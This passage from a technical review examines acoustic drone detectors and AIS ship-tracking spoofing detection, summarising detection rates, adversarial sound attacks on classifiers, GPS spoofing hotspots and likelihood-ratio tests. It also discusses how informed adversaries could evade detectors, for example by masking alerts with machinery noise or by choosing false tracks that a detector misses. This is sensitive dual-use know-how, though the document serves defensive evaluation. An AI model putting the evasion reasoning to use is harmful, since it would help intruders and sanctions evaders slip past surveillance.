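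Detectors can also learn to tolerate changes in pitch. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) describes a neural network trained partly on drone recordings shifted by up to five semitones, which lowers every frequency by up to 25% or raises it by up to 33%. With unchanged propellers, that range corresponds to 44% less thrust or 78% more, far beyond what a steady hover allows. Training on the shifted recordings made little difference to ordinary performance, raising detection on unfamiliar recordings from 81.8% to 82.5%, which is within the variation between training runs.

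The thrust argument has limits. The constant k is specific to one propeller, so it restricts what a pilot can change in flight more than what a builder can choose beforehand. The argument also doesn't account for other sounds that reach the microphone. An attacker who can't change the rotor's tone can still add a second sound, as all the attacks on audio systems described below do.

### Distance, wind and machinery

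Distance alone defeats these detectors quite soon. Reuter and colleagues, who work at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, tested their network on flights for which they knew the drone's position. They had set the threshold beforehand to give false alarms on 1% of background clips. These are the shares of drone clips detected by the version with the most varied training:

| Distance from microphone | One-second clips | Two-second clips |
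|---|---|---|
| 0–50 m | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| 50–100 m | 80.5% | 85.5% |
| 100–150 m | 52.2% | 67.5% |
| 150–200 m | 2.6% | 12.8% |

Detection was close to zero beyond 200 metres. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 150 metres in 10 seconds, so even a detector that works perfectly within that range gives little warning. The training data also came from the same microphone array, so the detector might do worse with an unfamiliar microphone. Longer clips help at a distance because a faint signal comes and goes, but they delay the alert.

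Wind, machinery and birdsong can cause false alarms. *Robust Drone Detection for Acoustic Monitoring Applications* (Ohlenbusch, Ahrens and colleagues, 2020) breaks down an older classifier's results by condition. The classifier recognised 93.5% of clips with a drone at close or moderate distance, 92.0% of clips with both a drone and construction noise, and 78.8% of clips with a quiet or very distant drone. With no drone present, it raised a false alarm on 16% of clips of heavy wind, 68% of clips of construction noise and 76% of clips of birdsong. The last two figures come from only 530 and 400 clips. A plausible cause of these false alarms is that both kinds of sound can last for a while and have harmonics in the same range as a drone's.

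Better training has reduced the problem but not removed it. The detector built by Reuter and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of about 1% on traffic recordings, but it mistook 17% of washing-machine clips, 16% of chainsaw clips and 14% of insect clips for drones. Someone who knows nothing about the classifier could hide a true alert among false ones by leaving a chainsaw running near a microphone.

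Conditions at a new site can do more damage than any single noise. Vilhurin and colleagues used recordings from Zvook, a Ukrainian developer of acoustic detectors with which all three are affiliated. They trained on field tests away from combat, tuned the system on winter recordings and tested it on spring recordings from combat zones at new locations. Their measure was the F-measure, also called F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

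F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Zvook's existing detector scored 96.4% on the winter recordings and 69.1% on the spring ones, where it missed 40% of the clips with small drones. The best new system, a pair of networks, reached 82.2% and missed 26%. It ranked even distant drones well above other sounds. However, people had labelled the recordings by ear, so a drone too faint for them to notice could not count as a miss.

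These results matter for evasion because an attacker does not have to beat the detector at its best. At 120 metres, roughly half of the one-second clips already fall below the threshold, and many of the others may be only slightly above it.

### A loudspeaker against a drone that locates itself by sound

The closest adversarial experiment concerns navigation. In *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2026) attacked a system that a drone uses to locate itself in a known room. The drone carries a ring of microphones that pick up its rotor noise echoing off the walls. The pattern of echoes depends on the drone's position, and a neural network converts that pattern into coordinates.

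The attacker controls one stationary loudspeaker in the room and has full access to the network. Because the drone moves, a single repeating sound has to work wherever the drone is. Shor and colleagues limited the loudspeaker to about half the average amplitude and power of the drone's own sound. They used a model of each room's echoes to compute what the microphones would receive, and did not fly a drone in the attack.

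In the main test, a simulated apartment, the attack raised the average error from 4.87% to 37.4% of the room's extent. In a room 10 metres across, that would be an increase from about half a metre to nearly 4 metres. A system that ignored its microphones and always guessed the middle of a square room would have an error of very roughly 30 to 40%, so the attack left the network with almost no useful information. White noise did much less harm, raising the error to 14.7% at the highest level that Shor and colleagues tried. They could also steer the estimate towards some chosen positions, but not others.

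The defence uses the fact that the drone controls its own rotors. Its controller can delay all of them by a small, known time j, which delays the rotor sound but not the loudspeaker's. Suppose r(t) is the rotor sound at one microphone and p(t) is the attacker's. Without a delay, the microphone records r(0) + p(0) at the start of a cycle. With a delay of j, the rotor sound from the start of the cycle arrives at time j, so the microphone then records r(0) + p(j). Subtracting one from the other removes the rotors:

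[r(0) + p(j)] − [r(0) + p(0)] = p(j) − p(0)

Repeating this for every j in the cycle recovers the attacker's whole waveform, apart from the constant p(0). The drone can then subtract that waveform from its recordings. Doing so reduced the average error to about 5.7%, close to its value without an attack.

This works only if the attacker's sound stays the same from one cycle to the next, and the measurement takes several seconds. Shor and colleagues argue that an attacker could not react in time to changes in rotor phase, because sound takes time to travel. But an attacker could break the assumption by varying the sound without reacting to those changes, and they did not test that case.

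The experiment shows that a modest added sound can mislead a network that interprets rotor noise, but it doesn't show that a drone can hide from microphones on the ground. In the experiment, an outsider disrupts the drone's navigation, whereas in evasion the drone's operator attacks a defender's detector. A wrong position is enough to defeat navigation, but a ground detector fails only if it reports no drone at all, and an added sound may make the drone easier to notice. The experiment's model of a furnished apartment also leaves out the distance and wind of an outdoor site.

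The defence does not apply to a listener on the ground either, because it cannot control the intruder's rotors and so cannot delay them to separate their sound from other sounds.

### Attacks on other sound classifiers

An earlier study is closer to the detection problem because it attacked a classifier. Ba Nabila, Viegas and colleagues (2023), in *A Generative Adversarial Network-based Attack for Audio-based Condition Monitoring Systems*, recorded a drone with an onboard microphone and trained three networks to tell undamaged propellers from broken ones. Their attacker did not know the networks but had recordings of both conditions. Another model learned to generate a sound that would mislead the classifier, and the researchers mixed it into the recordings digitally.

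The control was everyday noise, such as voices and engines, mixed in at the same strength. The last two columns give results for the version of the attack most like evasion, which is meant to make broken propellers pass as normal.

| Network | F-measure, clean | F-measure, everyday noise | F-measure, general attack | Faults missed, everyday noise | Faults missed, attack to hide them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
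| ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 4% | 6% |
| AlexNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 5% | 32% |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 8% | 39% |

The study's summary gives losses in F-measure of 13.3%, 20% and 37.8% relative to random noise. The table confirms that these are proportions of 0.90, so the absolute losses are 0.12, 0.18 and 0.34. The attempt to hide faults worked on two of the networks but hardly at all on ResNet-18.

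These figures are less reliable because of how the researchers split their data. They report more than 432,000 one-second clips from four hours of recording, or 30 clips for every second, so the clips must overlap or repeat across microphones. They assigned the clips to training and testing at random, which would put near copies of the same moment in both sets. Shulman measured the effect of a milder version of this mistake on a public collection of drone sounds. Keeping each recording session entirely in one set lowered a simple detector's detection rate from 93.7% to 87.5%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ba Nabila and colleagues' scores without the attack are therefore probably too high, and the attack's effect on a properly tested classifier could be larger or smaller than they found.

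They also point out that the added sound raises the energy in the spectrogram, so a simple check of energy levels could reveal the attack. Many systems remove that clue. Reuter and colleagues, for example, scale every clip to the same loudness before analysis, which makes sense when drones fly at different distances.

In a master's thesis, *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection*, Alexandropoulos (2025) attacked classifiers of everyday and urban sounds without access to their internals. The best attack succeeded 76% of the time against the most vulnerable model when the original sound had about three times the power of the alteration. When the original had 30 to 100 times the power, success fell to 40–50% on vulnerable models and below 20% on more robust ones. Success thus depended a good deal on the model, which fits the uneven results on propellers.

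None of these classifiers was built to detect drones outdoors. The results make it likely that acoustic drone detectors have the same kind of weakness, since they use similar networks and spectrograms, but the results don't show how often an intruder could exploit it.

### Training on varied noise

Mixing background noise into the training clips helps in natural conditions. When Vilhurin and colleagues did so, the share of drone clips that their network detected in the spring test rose from 45.3% to 76.9%. Precision fell from 87.2% to 74.4%, so a larger share of its alerts were false. Later changes to the network raised precision above 92% but lowered the share of drone clips it detected to about 67%.

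Reuter and colleagues gained more from starting with a network already trained to recognise a wide range of everyday sounds, which raised detection on unfamiliar drone recordings from 70.1% to 78.3%. Simulating different microphones as well raised it to 81.6%, and then mixing in background noise added only 0.2 points. These figures are averages. On the hardest recordings, which came from the web, all the measures together raised detection from 16.6% to 66.2%.

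Both groups also tried to stop their networks from relying on one part of the signature. Vilhurin and colleagues masked portions of the loudest stretch of each training clip, and Reuter and colleagues masked random bands of frequency. Neither kind of masking noticeably improved detection. Masking might still help against an attacker who can disturb only part of the signature. This would be easy to test, but neither group used designed attacks in training or testing.

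Cleaning the sound before classification has at least been tested against attacks. Alexandropoulos used a network that reconstructs each clip without its noise, which cut the attacks' success by 5–10% with no noticeable loss of accuracy on clean clips. He also compared the classifier's output before and after cleaning and treated a change as a sign of tampering. This check raised no false alarms in his test but caught only about 34% of the altered clips.

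### Arrays and several listening posts

A microphone array records the same sound at several points and uses the differences in arrival time to find its direction. It can strengthen sound from one direction relative to the rest by delaying the channels so that they line up, then adding them. Shulman gives the maximum gain for M microphones as 10 · log₁₀(M) decibels, or 9 decibels for eight. Sound loses 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, so a 9-decibel gain would multiply the range by about 2.8 if nothing else changed. The formula assumes that the noise at each microphone is unrelated to the noise at the others, which is not true of noise from a nearby generator.

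A microphone array makes evasion harder for an attacker with a loudspeaker on the ground, because the added sound and the drone's sound arrive from different directions. But separating them is hard at low frequencies. The smallest angle an array can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the array's width. At 200 hertz the wavelength is about 1.7 metres, so an array would have to be some 10 metres across to separate sources 10 degrees apart. More elaborate processing can resolve smaller angles. Higher harmonics are also easier to separate, but air absorbs them first. An array can't use direction to separate the sounds if the drone itself emits both.

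Two or more posts spaced apart can combine their measurements to locate a drone. In Shulman's simulation of an eight-microphone array, with noise ten times as powerful as the signal, the typical error in direction was 1.6 to 4 degrees, depending on the method. That is a sideways error of 3 to 7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which would be accurate enough for a useful consistency check. The bearings to a real drone should cross at one point and move smoothly, while a loudspeaker beside one post would affect that post far more than its neighbours.

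Because microphones have a short range, checking one post against another takes about twice as many posts. If a post is reliable to 100 metres, posts every 200 metres along a fence cover each point once, and covering each point twice requires posts every 100 metres. A 3-kilometre fence would then need about 30 posts instead of 15. Posts also often disagree when no attacker is present, since one may be 60 metres from the drone and the next 160. The system would have to allow for distance and wind before treating one post's failure to detect a drone as suspicious. Shulman tested only single arrays, and tested direction-finding only in simulation, so the case for using several posts against an informed attacker rests on geometry, without a measured detection rate.

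## How are false AIS tracks detected?

Ship-tracking software can check a position report against what is physically possible, the ship's earlier reports, the area's usual traffic and reports from nearby ships. Comparing reports from nearby ships is the best of these methods for revealing GPS interference across a region. None of them reliably detects a false but plausible track from a single ship.

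### Four causes of a strange track

Many strange tracks come from faulty equipment or bad data. In *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets*, Kiersztyn, Czerwinski and colleagues (2025) examined records of tankers in the Baltic Sea. Some records showed ships listed as moored but heading for the shore at 102 knots. The highest speed AIS can report is 102.2 knots, so the speed field was probably corrupted or misread.

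Two ships may also broadcast the same identity number, and tracking software joins their positions into one track that leaps back and forth. Or a relay may resend an old position with a new time. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) describes a case in Korean waters where a ship moving at 7.1 metres per second reported its position, and the same report reappeared 57 seconds later. The ship had covered about 400 metres by then, so it seemed to jump backwards.

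A strange track can result from outside GPS interference, self-spoofing or the crew switching off the transponder. Spoofed GPS signals produce false positions, while jamming usually makes the reports stop or become irregular.

An AIS report contains the position the transponder received, but not the underlying GPS signal. A broken receiver, a counterfeit signal and a dishonest crew can therefore all produce the same message.

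| Cause | What the records usually show | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or data fault | Jumps, repeated positions or gaps on one ship | Self-spoofing, or interference that reached only one ship |
| Outside GPS interference | False positions or gaps on several ships at once | A fault in a shared receiver or data feed |
| Self-spoofing | False positions on one ship | Faulty equipment, or two ships with one identity number |
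| Transponder switched off | A gap on one ship | Jamming, a broken transponder or poor reception |

Faults greatly outnumber interference, at least around Korea. Park, Cho and Son analysed about 966 million AIS messages from 37,460 ships in November and December 2024, a period in which the South Korean military had announced GPS jamming. Their software sorted the position errors like this:

| Explanation given by the software | Reports | Ships |
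|---|---|---|
| Two ships sharing an identity number | 976,820 | 144 |
| Old positions sent again | 2,442,344 | 12,709 |
| Persistent fault on one ship | 870,261 | 76 |
| Short-lived fault on one ship | 115,513 | 2,157 |
| Distortion shared by several ships | 424 | 134 |

Only the last row, which covers 48 events and about one in 10,000 of the reports in the table, is consistent with spoofing from outside the ship. But the labels come from rules, and nobody inspected the ships. One ship reported positions in the same displaced patch of sea on all 47 days that it transmitted, and the software labeled this a persistent fault. A ship that falsified its position every day could receive the same label.

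### Impossible speeds and predicted positions

The simplest check divides the distance between two reports by the time between them. Suppose a cargo ship reports two positions 40 kilometres apart within 10 minutes:

40 km ÷ (10/60) h = 240 km/h ≈ 130 knots

Large container ships have design speeds of about 19 to 25 knots, and fast patrol boats sprint at 35 to 45 knots, according to figures that Raymaker and colleagues collected. No cargo ship reaches 130 knots, so at least one position is false or the reports came from two ships, but the calculation can't show which. Gaps in reporting weaken the check, because the same two positions reported an hour apart would imply a speed of about 22 knots, which is ordinary for a container ship.

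Another check compares each position with a map of the world's water. It is nearly conclusive when a ship appears well inland, but false positions are often at sea. Only 3% of the episodes that Raymaker and colleagues found came from positions on land.

A ship can also report an ordinary speed and an impossible movement. Suppose a ship is steaming north at 20 knots. Six minutes later it should be about 3.7 kilometres further north, but its next report puts it 3.7 kilometres to the south. The implied speed is still 20 knots, so the speed check finds nothing wrong. A Kalman filter finds a gap of 7.4 kilometres, because it takes direction into account. In simplified form it repeats two steps:

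predicted position = last estimate + estimated velocity × elapsed time

new estimate = predicted position + K × (reported position − predicted position)

K is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the assumed accuracy of new reports relative to the filter's prediction. The filter updates its velocity estimate in a similar way. Small errors in speed and course grow with time, so Raymaker and colleagues restart the filter after a gap of several minutes.

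A turning ship departs from the filter's straight-line prediction even if it reports its true position. Park, Cho and Son use two models of motion, one for straight courses and one for steady turns, and weight them by how well each fits the reports. This reduces the error in turns, but either kind of Kalman filter also corrects its estimate with each new report, even a false one. The gap between the predicted and reported positions is therefore largest when a ship jumps onto a false track, and it shrinks if the false track then runs smoothly.

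### Comparison with normal routes

A ship can obey the laws of motion and still be somewhere odd. To catch this, a model has to learn where ships usually go. Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues (2019), in *GeoTrackNet*, trained a neural network on a dataset of more than 4.2 million AIS messages to estimate how probable a track is. The usual way to score a track with such a model is to add up how surprising each report is, given the reports before it:

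surprise = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the report at time t and p is the probability the model assigns to it. A ship that leaves a busy shipping lane for no apparent reason receives a high score. A zigzag course may be normal on a fishing ground but unusual in a shipping lane, so Nguyen and colleagues compare each track with what is normal in its location.

Another approach is to train a separate model for each kind of anomaly. *Leveraging Graph and Deep Learning Uncertainties to Detect Anomalous Trajectories* (2021) describes one model for abnormal routes and others for unusual turns and loss of the AIS signal, all tested on data from the Baltic.

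Comparing tracks with normal routes can reveal unusual voyages that physical checks miss. However, a ship that accurately reports a detour around a storm may get a higher anomaly score than one whose false track follows the usual lane.

### Comparison with nearby ships

A counterfeit GPS signal can affect every receiver in range, so it tends to displace several ships at about the same time, whereas a ship that falsifies its own messages changes only its own track. If one ship appears to jump inland while nearby ships report normal movement, the cause is probably on that ship.

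*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea simply. The software looks for implausible jumps and keeps an event only if at least two ships jump from the same area to almost exactly the same point. Raymaker and colleagues use a looser test. They draw a line from each ship's last credible position before an episode to its first credible position afterwards. They mark a hotspot where the lines of different ships cross and the episodes overlap in time and recur.

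Comparing ships with others nearby can also help explain gaps in AIS tracks. On 26 December 2024, five ships within about 10 kilometres of each other southwest of the Korean island of Jeju all disappeared from AIS for 16 minutes. Park, Cho and Son found that 356 other ships within about 150 kilometres were still reporting, which makes a general reception failure unlikely. It is also unlikely that five crews switched their transponders off and on together by chance. Local jamming is a reasonable explanation, though nobody measured the radio signal.

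Agreement between ships is weaker evidence of spoofing when few ships agree. In the Korean study's main example of suspected spoofing, the positions of two ships jumped by about 200 metres, while a third ship nearby was unaffected. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that reflected GPS signals and ordinary jitter can cause errors of up to a few hundred metres, so they would not count a displacement this small as evidence of spoofing.

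A shared data fault can also look like a shared GPS fault. Around Amsterdam, Winkel and colleagues found many ships that apparently jumped to distant places, including some in Africa, in a pattern that seemed to recur daily. These events passed both stages of their test, but Winkel and colleagues think they were probably data errors. An error in a single coordinate shifts a ship's reported position exactly north–south or east–west, so the researchers discard jumps in those directions.

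### A global count of GPS interference

In September 2026, Raymaker and colleagues published what they describe as the first global measurement of large-scale GPS spoofing at sea. The study covered over 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Most of the data came from Spire Global, a company that collects AIS messages with satellites and ground stations.

An episode counted only when most of a ship's reports over a sustained period failed a physical check. There were 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, less than 1% of the total, lasting 31,328 hours in total. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. Just over half of the affected ships had one episode, while 8% had 20 or more.

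The episodes formed 31 hotspots, which the researchers graded by the strength of the evidence:

| Grade | Hotspots | Evidence | Areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | Distinctive pattern, supported by outside reports | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz, East Asian seas |
| Newly identified | 9 | Distinctive pattern, no outside reports | North Sea and Baltic, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
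| Suggestive | 9 | Several ships affected, less distinctive pattern | Chinese and Russian rivers, Celtic Sea, Adriatic |

The study claims strong evidence of GPS spoofing at 22 hotspots, counting both the corroborated and the newly identified ones. Groups of dishonest ships are unlikely to have produced these hotspots, because many unrelated operators would have had to falsify their positions in the same way at the same time. The median hotspot contained ships of five types from 30 flag States, and 72% of its ships showed the same pattern of displacement.

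The most precise evidence comes from the Red Sea. On 21 January 2025, the bulk carrier *Charmous* appeared to leave its course near Port Sudan and follow a perfectly straight line. At least 11 other ships within 50 kilometres showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The latitude of false tracks in this area matched, to five decimal places of a degree (about a metre), that of the *MSC Antonia*'s false track before it ran aground in May 2025. The same source had probably been active for months before the accident.

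In the eastern Mediterranean, dozens of ships appeared to jump to Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan, which no crew would mistake for its own position. The jumps came in bursts that coincided with escalations in the Gaza war. The researchers suggest that air defence caused them and that the ships were not the intended targets. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. One was the cruise ship *Astoria Grande*. The researchers could compare its false track with its regular route between Sochi, Istanbul and Trabzon, which was public.

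Winkel and colleagues found several of the same patterns a year later, using different software and a different data source. Between December 2025 and February 2026, ships in Haifa harbour again appeared at the Jordanian airport, and ships near Novorossiysk and Sevastopol again appeared to jump between circles. False circles also appeared in Moscow, apparently from vessels on the Moscow River. The false circles were smooth and shared by several ships, whereas circles from real manoeuvres or fishing were irregular and usually belonged to one ship.

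### How solid are the hotspots?

The evidence is stronger for some of the 22 hotspots than for others. Raymaker and colleagues give two counts of affected ships for several areas. The low count includes only ships that met the rule for a sustained episode, while the high count includes any ship with at least one implausible report. The figures for the last three areas are peaks.

| Area | Low count | High count |
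|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | 902 | 2,297 |
| Israel and the Red Sea | 58 | 1,002 |
| Canary Islands | 7 | 403 |
| Gulf of Mexico | 13 | 1,196 |
| Panama Canal | 9 | 559 |

The high count is about two and a half times the low one in the Black Sea and 92 times the low one in the Gulf of Mexico. The high counts probably include many ordinary errors, since 14% of the ships in the Korean data produced at least one implausible movement.

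The Gulf hotspot is also doubtful because it rests on a single day, 31 December 2024, when the reported positions of almost 200 ships jumped north–south and east–west, in some cases by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues treat the uniform directions as a sign of spoofing, but Winkel and colleagues would discard such jumps as possible errors in one coordinate. The timing favours spoofing, because random errors would not affect so many ships at once. The same event also appears in public data from the U.S. government, which makes a fault in Spire's processing less likely. Even so, a shared fault in how AIS messages were handled would explain the directions of the jumps better than a false GPS signal would.

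Other grades may be too cautious. The study lists all five North Sea and Baltic hotspots as newly identified, but one is centred on the coast near Kaliningrad, and Winkel and colleagues cite earlier field observations of spoofing there.

Nobody knows the true positions of most of these ships, so the study has no measured rate of false alarms or missed cases, which its reviewers raised as a concern. Raymaker and colleagues instead checked 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. The highest share of ships their software flagged in any port was 0.8%, in Hamburg, which they traced to shared identity numbers. The ports are not a perfect control because one of them, Hong Kong, is close to the centre of a corroborated hotspot.

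All 31 hotspots remained when the permitted gap between predicted and reported positions ranged from less than half to twice its usual value, so they don't depend on one arbitrary limit. However, hotspots caused by a data error shared by many ships would also remain.

The researchers call their result a lower bound on global spoofing because their rules leave out small displacements, short episodes, tracks with mostly plausible reports, and interference that affects only one ship. This is correct if the hotspots they counted are real, but a few of the weaker ones may not be.

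### The tanker *Hyperion*

The hotspots concern ships whose positions other people falsified. To detect self-spoofing, Raymaker and colleagues compared the identity numbers of ships with false positions against American, European and British sanctions lists. They found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships, mostly oil tankers, that had probably falsified their own positions.

The main example is the *Hyperion*, a tanker that several governments sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. On voyages between Russia's Pacific ports and China, it reported clusters of false positions inland near Vladivostok. Other ships on the same route at the same time did not report similar positions, which suggests the cause was on board the *Hyperion*.

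The case is persuasive but not proven. The reported positions formed circles, but regional interference in the Black Sea produces the same shape, so the shape of the track can't identify the cause. The conclusion depends on comparison with neighbouring ships, and interference may not affect every ship in the area equally. A faulty transponder could also be responsible. The *Hyperion*'s trade gives it a motive to falsify its position but doesn't show that it did so. A radar track or satellite image that showed the ship elsewhere would establish that the positions were false, but not who or what had falsified them.

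The range of 16 to 215 is wide for similar reasons. Its upper end includes sanctioned ships with as few as one implausible report. Some sanctioned ships' identity numbers also appeared on other vessels, so a record under a tanker's number may not belong to that tanker.

Insurers, ports and the societies that certify ships treat AIS silence as a warning sign, and even a sanctioned tanker needs insurance and access to ports. A crew that wants to hide its ship's location therefore has a reason to broadcast false positions, which keep the record continuous, instead of switching the transponder off. False positions may fool a regulator or commodity trader who follows the ship from another continent, though not a harbour master who can see it.

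### Why one plausible track is hard to catch

Regional spoofing is easy to spot partly because the spoofers often don't need it to look natural. A crew that falsifies its own ship's track wants the track to look believable, and the physical checks and the model of normal traffic are likely to miss a believable track.

Comparing a ship with its neighbours doesn't help either, because an honest ship would also have honest neighbours. The comparison exposes the *Hyperion* only because its false positions were already strange. The regional methods set isolated cases aside. Winkel and colleagues exclude them, and Raymaker and colleagues place them in a category for ships that are self-spoofing or faulty. Park, Cho and Son treat them as errors, and acknowledge that this makes their method less sensitive to the spoofing of a single ship.

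In the Korean data, about 2,200 ships showed errors that the software attributed to a fault on the individual ship. Suppose that 1 ship in 1,000, or 37 in total, had falsified its track, and that a detector flagged all 37 along with the 2,200. Fewer than 2% of the flagged ships would have falsified their tracks, and an authority that boarded them all would mostly find worn-out receivers.

An investigator can improve these odds with information from outside the track, such as a sanctions list, the ship's ownership or a cargo that doesn't match the reported voyage. This narrows the search to ships with a motive, but makes a dishonest ship with a clean record less likely to attract attention.

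### What learned detectors have been tested on

Machine learning might find subtler signs than fixed rules do, but the published scores are easy to misread. *Machine Learning-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Maritime Navigation Using AIS Data* (2020) reports nearly 100% accuracy in detecting ships that had switched off their AIS. However, the training data labelled a case as anomalous whenever more than a set number of consecutive messages were missing. A network can score almost perfectly on such data by learning to count missing messages, so the score isn't evidence that anyone had switched off the AIS.

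In *AIS-LLM*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined a neural network for AIS tracks with a small language model. The system predicts a ship's course, estimates its risk of collision, looks for anomalies and explains the results in words. To test anomaly detection, they took real tracks from the waters near the Greek port of Piraeus and shifted the position or changed the heading or speed in some of them.

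| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS-LLM | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Autoformer | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| DLinear | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| TimesNet | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| iTransformer | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

AIS-LLM did best, but it still missed 56% of the anomalies, even though none were designed to evade it. About a third of its alerts were false.

Preparing the data can also remove possible evidence of falsification. Park, Jung and colleagues removed reports with speeds above 30 knots as probable errors, along with all positions within one nautical mile of the coast. They then filled short gaps with evenly spaced positions. These steps are normal for predicting a ship's course, but they delete impossible jumps, activity close to ports and brief silences. If the detector misses an anomaly, the written explanation will probably describe the voyage as normal too, because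 the language model composes it from the system's own numerical results.

Artificial anomalies are still useful because they come with correct labels, which real cases almost never do. Park, Cho and Son cite a 2022 survey of 44 studies of AIS anomalies, none of which had checked its detector against confirmed GPS interference. Researchers can use artificial anomalies to rank detectors and identify poor ones. Such a test measures the average detection rate across the alterations the researchers chose.

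An informed adversary picks whichever of those alterations the detector is likely to miss, rather than choosing at random. Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 injected tracks, a recall of 95%. A ship's operator who knows how the detector works will look for a false track like the five it missed. If one of those five serves the operator's purpose, catching the other 95 doesn't prevent the evasion. Because recall measures average performance, it can improve without removing the weak point that an adversary would exploit.

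Park, Jung and colleagues did not test AIS-LLM against ships that were trying to evade it, so its recall for such ships could be much lower than the 44% they measured. There is also a mathematical limit on how well any detector can separate false tracks from true ones that closely resemble them.

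## How well can a detector do against a ship that knows its rules?

A detector's performance against such a ship depends on how far the ship departs from its normal movement, relative to the ordinary variation in that movement, and on whether anyone observes the ship during the departure. Researchers at NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in Italy, with university colleagues, have analysed one such case, in which a ship switches off its AIS, leaves its route to meet another ship and then returns. In some of their tests, a ship that knew the detector and the times of observation could reduce its risk of detection almost to the false-alarm rate. Well-timed observations raised the risk again.

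### A model of an honest ship

Ships in the open sea seldom turn, and they keep a nearly constant speed to save fuel. Small disturbances still make the velocity fluctuate. In 2018 d'Afflisio, Braca and colleagues, in *Detecting Anomalous Deviations from Standard Maritime Routes Using the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, built a detector on a model of these fluctuations. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is a quantity that varies at random but keeps returning towards a preferred value. For velocity in one direction, over a short time Δt:

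change in velocity = γ × (v − current velocity) × Δt + random disturbance

Here v is the preferred velocity and γ sets how quickly the ship returns to it. The Kalman checks described earlier compare reports that are seconds or minutes apart, whereas this model can predict a ship's position after hours without a report.

The return towards v keeps the prediction useful over a long gap. Without it, the uncertainty in position grows with time to the power 1.5, so it is about 42 times as large after 12 hours as after one. The return slows this growth to roughly the square root of time, so the uncertainty is only about 3.5 times as large and a detour is easier to detect.

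In one simulation, a ship travelling at 8 metres per second (about 16 knots) was silent for 12 hours, long enough to cover about 346 kilometres. The model's settings imply a standard deviation of about 2.3 kilometres in each direction around the ship's expected position. An honest ship could easily reappear 2 kilometres from that position, but hardly ever 10 kilometres away.

### Did the ship change its velocity?

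The detector compares two hypotheses about the silent period:

- H₀: the ship kept its preferred velocity, v₀, throughout.
- H₁: the ship changed its preferred velocity at least once, then returned to v₀.

The data are the last AIS report before the gap, the first one after it, and any radar or satellite observations in between. The detector calculates how well each hypothesis explains the data. It does not know what velocities a deviating ship would have used, so for H₁ it takes the ones that fit best. This makes it a generalised likelihood-ratio test:

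Λ = ln (likelihood of the data with the best-fitting velocities / likelihood of the data with v₀)

The detector raises the alarm when Λ exceeds the threshold. The best-fitting velocities always match the data at least as well as v₀ does, so the threshold has to allow for that advantage.

How often the test succeeds depends largely on a number called the non-centrality parameter, λ. For a single measured quantity,

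λ = ((μ − μ₀) / σ)²

where μ is its average value if the ship deviates, μ₀ is its average value if the ship does not, and σ is the standard deviation in both cases. If a detour would leave the ship 4.6 kilometres from its expected position, and the standard deviation is 2.3 kilometres, λ is 4. With several measurements, the formula also takes account of the correlations between them.

λ is twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how well data can distinguish one hypothesis from another:

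D = average of ln (f₁ / f₀) when H₁ is true

Here f₁ and f₀ are the probability densities of the data under H₁ and H₀. When λ is large, deviating ships produce data that honest ships hardly ever produce. When λ is small, their data overlap, and a threshold low enough to catch most deviating ships will also flag many honest ones. At λ = 0 the two distributions are identical, and the detector can do no better than flag ships at random.

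### What is an extra observation worth?

Suppose a defender knows exactly how a detour would shift the measurements, and each independent observation, or look, adds 1 to λ. The detection probability is then

P = Q(Q⁻¹(F) − √λ)

where F is the false-alarm rate and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Q⁻¹(F) is about 2.33. Four looks give √λ = 2, so the detection probability is Q(0.33), or 37%.

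| Looks | λ | Shift known, 1% false alarms | Shift known, 0.1% false alarms | Four unknown quantities, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 9 | 9 | 75% | 46% | 43% |
| 16 | 16 | 95% | 82% | 77% |

An unknown shift is harder to detect. The last column is for a detector that has to estimate four quantities, such as the shifts in position and velocity along two axes. Random variation in any of the four can look like a detour, so the detector needs a higher threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate.

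In practice, some radar looks help a detector more than others. In their 12-hour simulation, d'Afflisio and colleagues added radar looks at different times and calculated λ for each combination. The detection rates below follow from their formula, assuming a 1% false-alarm rate and a detector that does not know when the ship changed course.

| Observations | λ | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| AIS reports before and after the gap | 3.3 | 11% |
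| AIS and a look while the ship is far from its expected position | 51.0 | over 99% |
| AIS and a look 54 minutes later, when the ship is close to it | 7.4 | 22% |
| AIS and both of these looks | 134.4 | over 99% |
| AIS and a look late in the gap | 4.1 | 9% |
| AIS and a look even later | 3.6 | 8% |
| AIS and both late looks | 4.1 | 7% |

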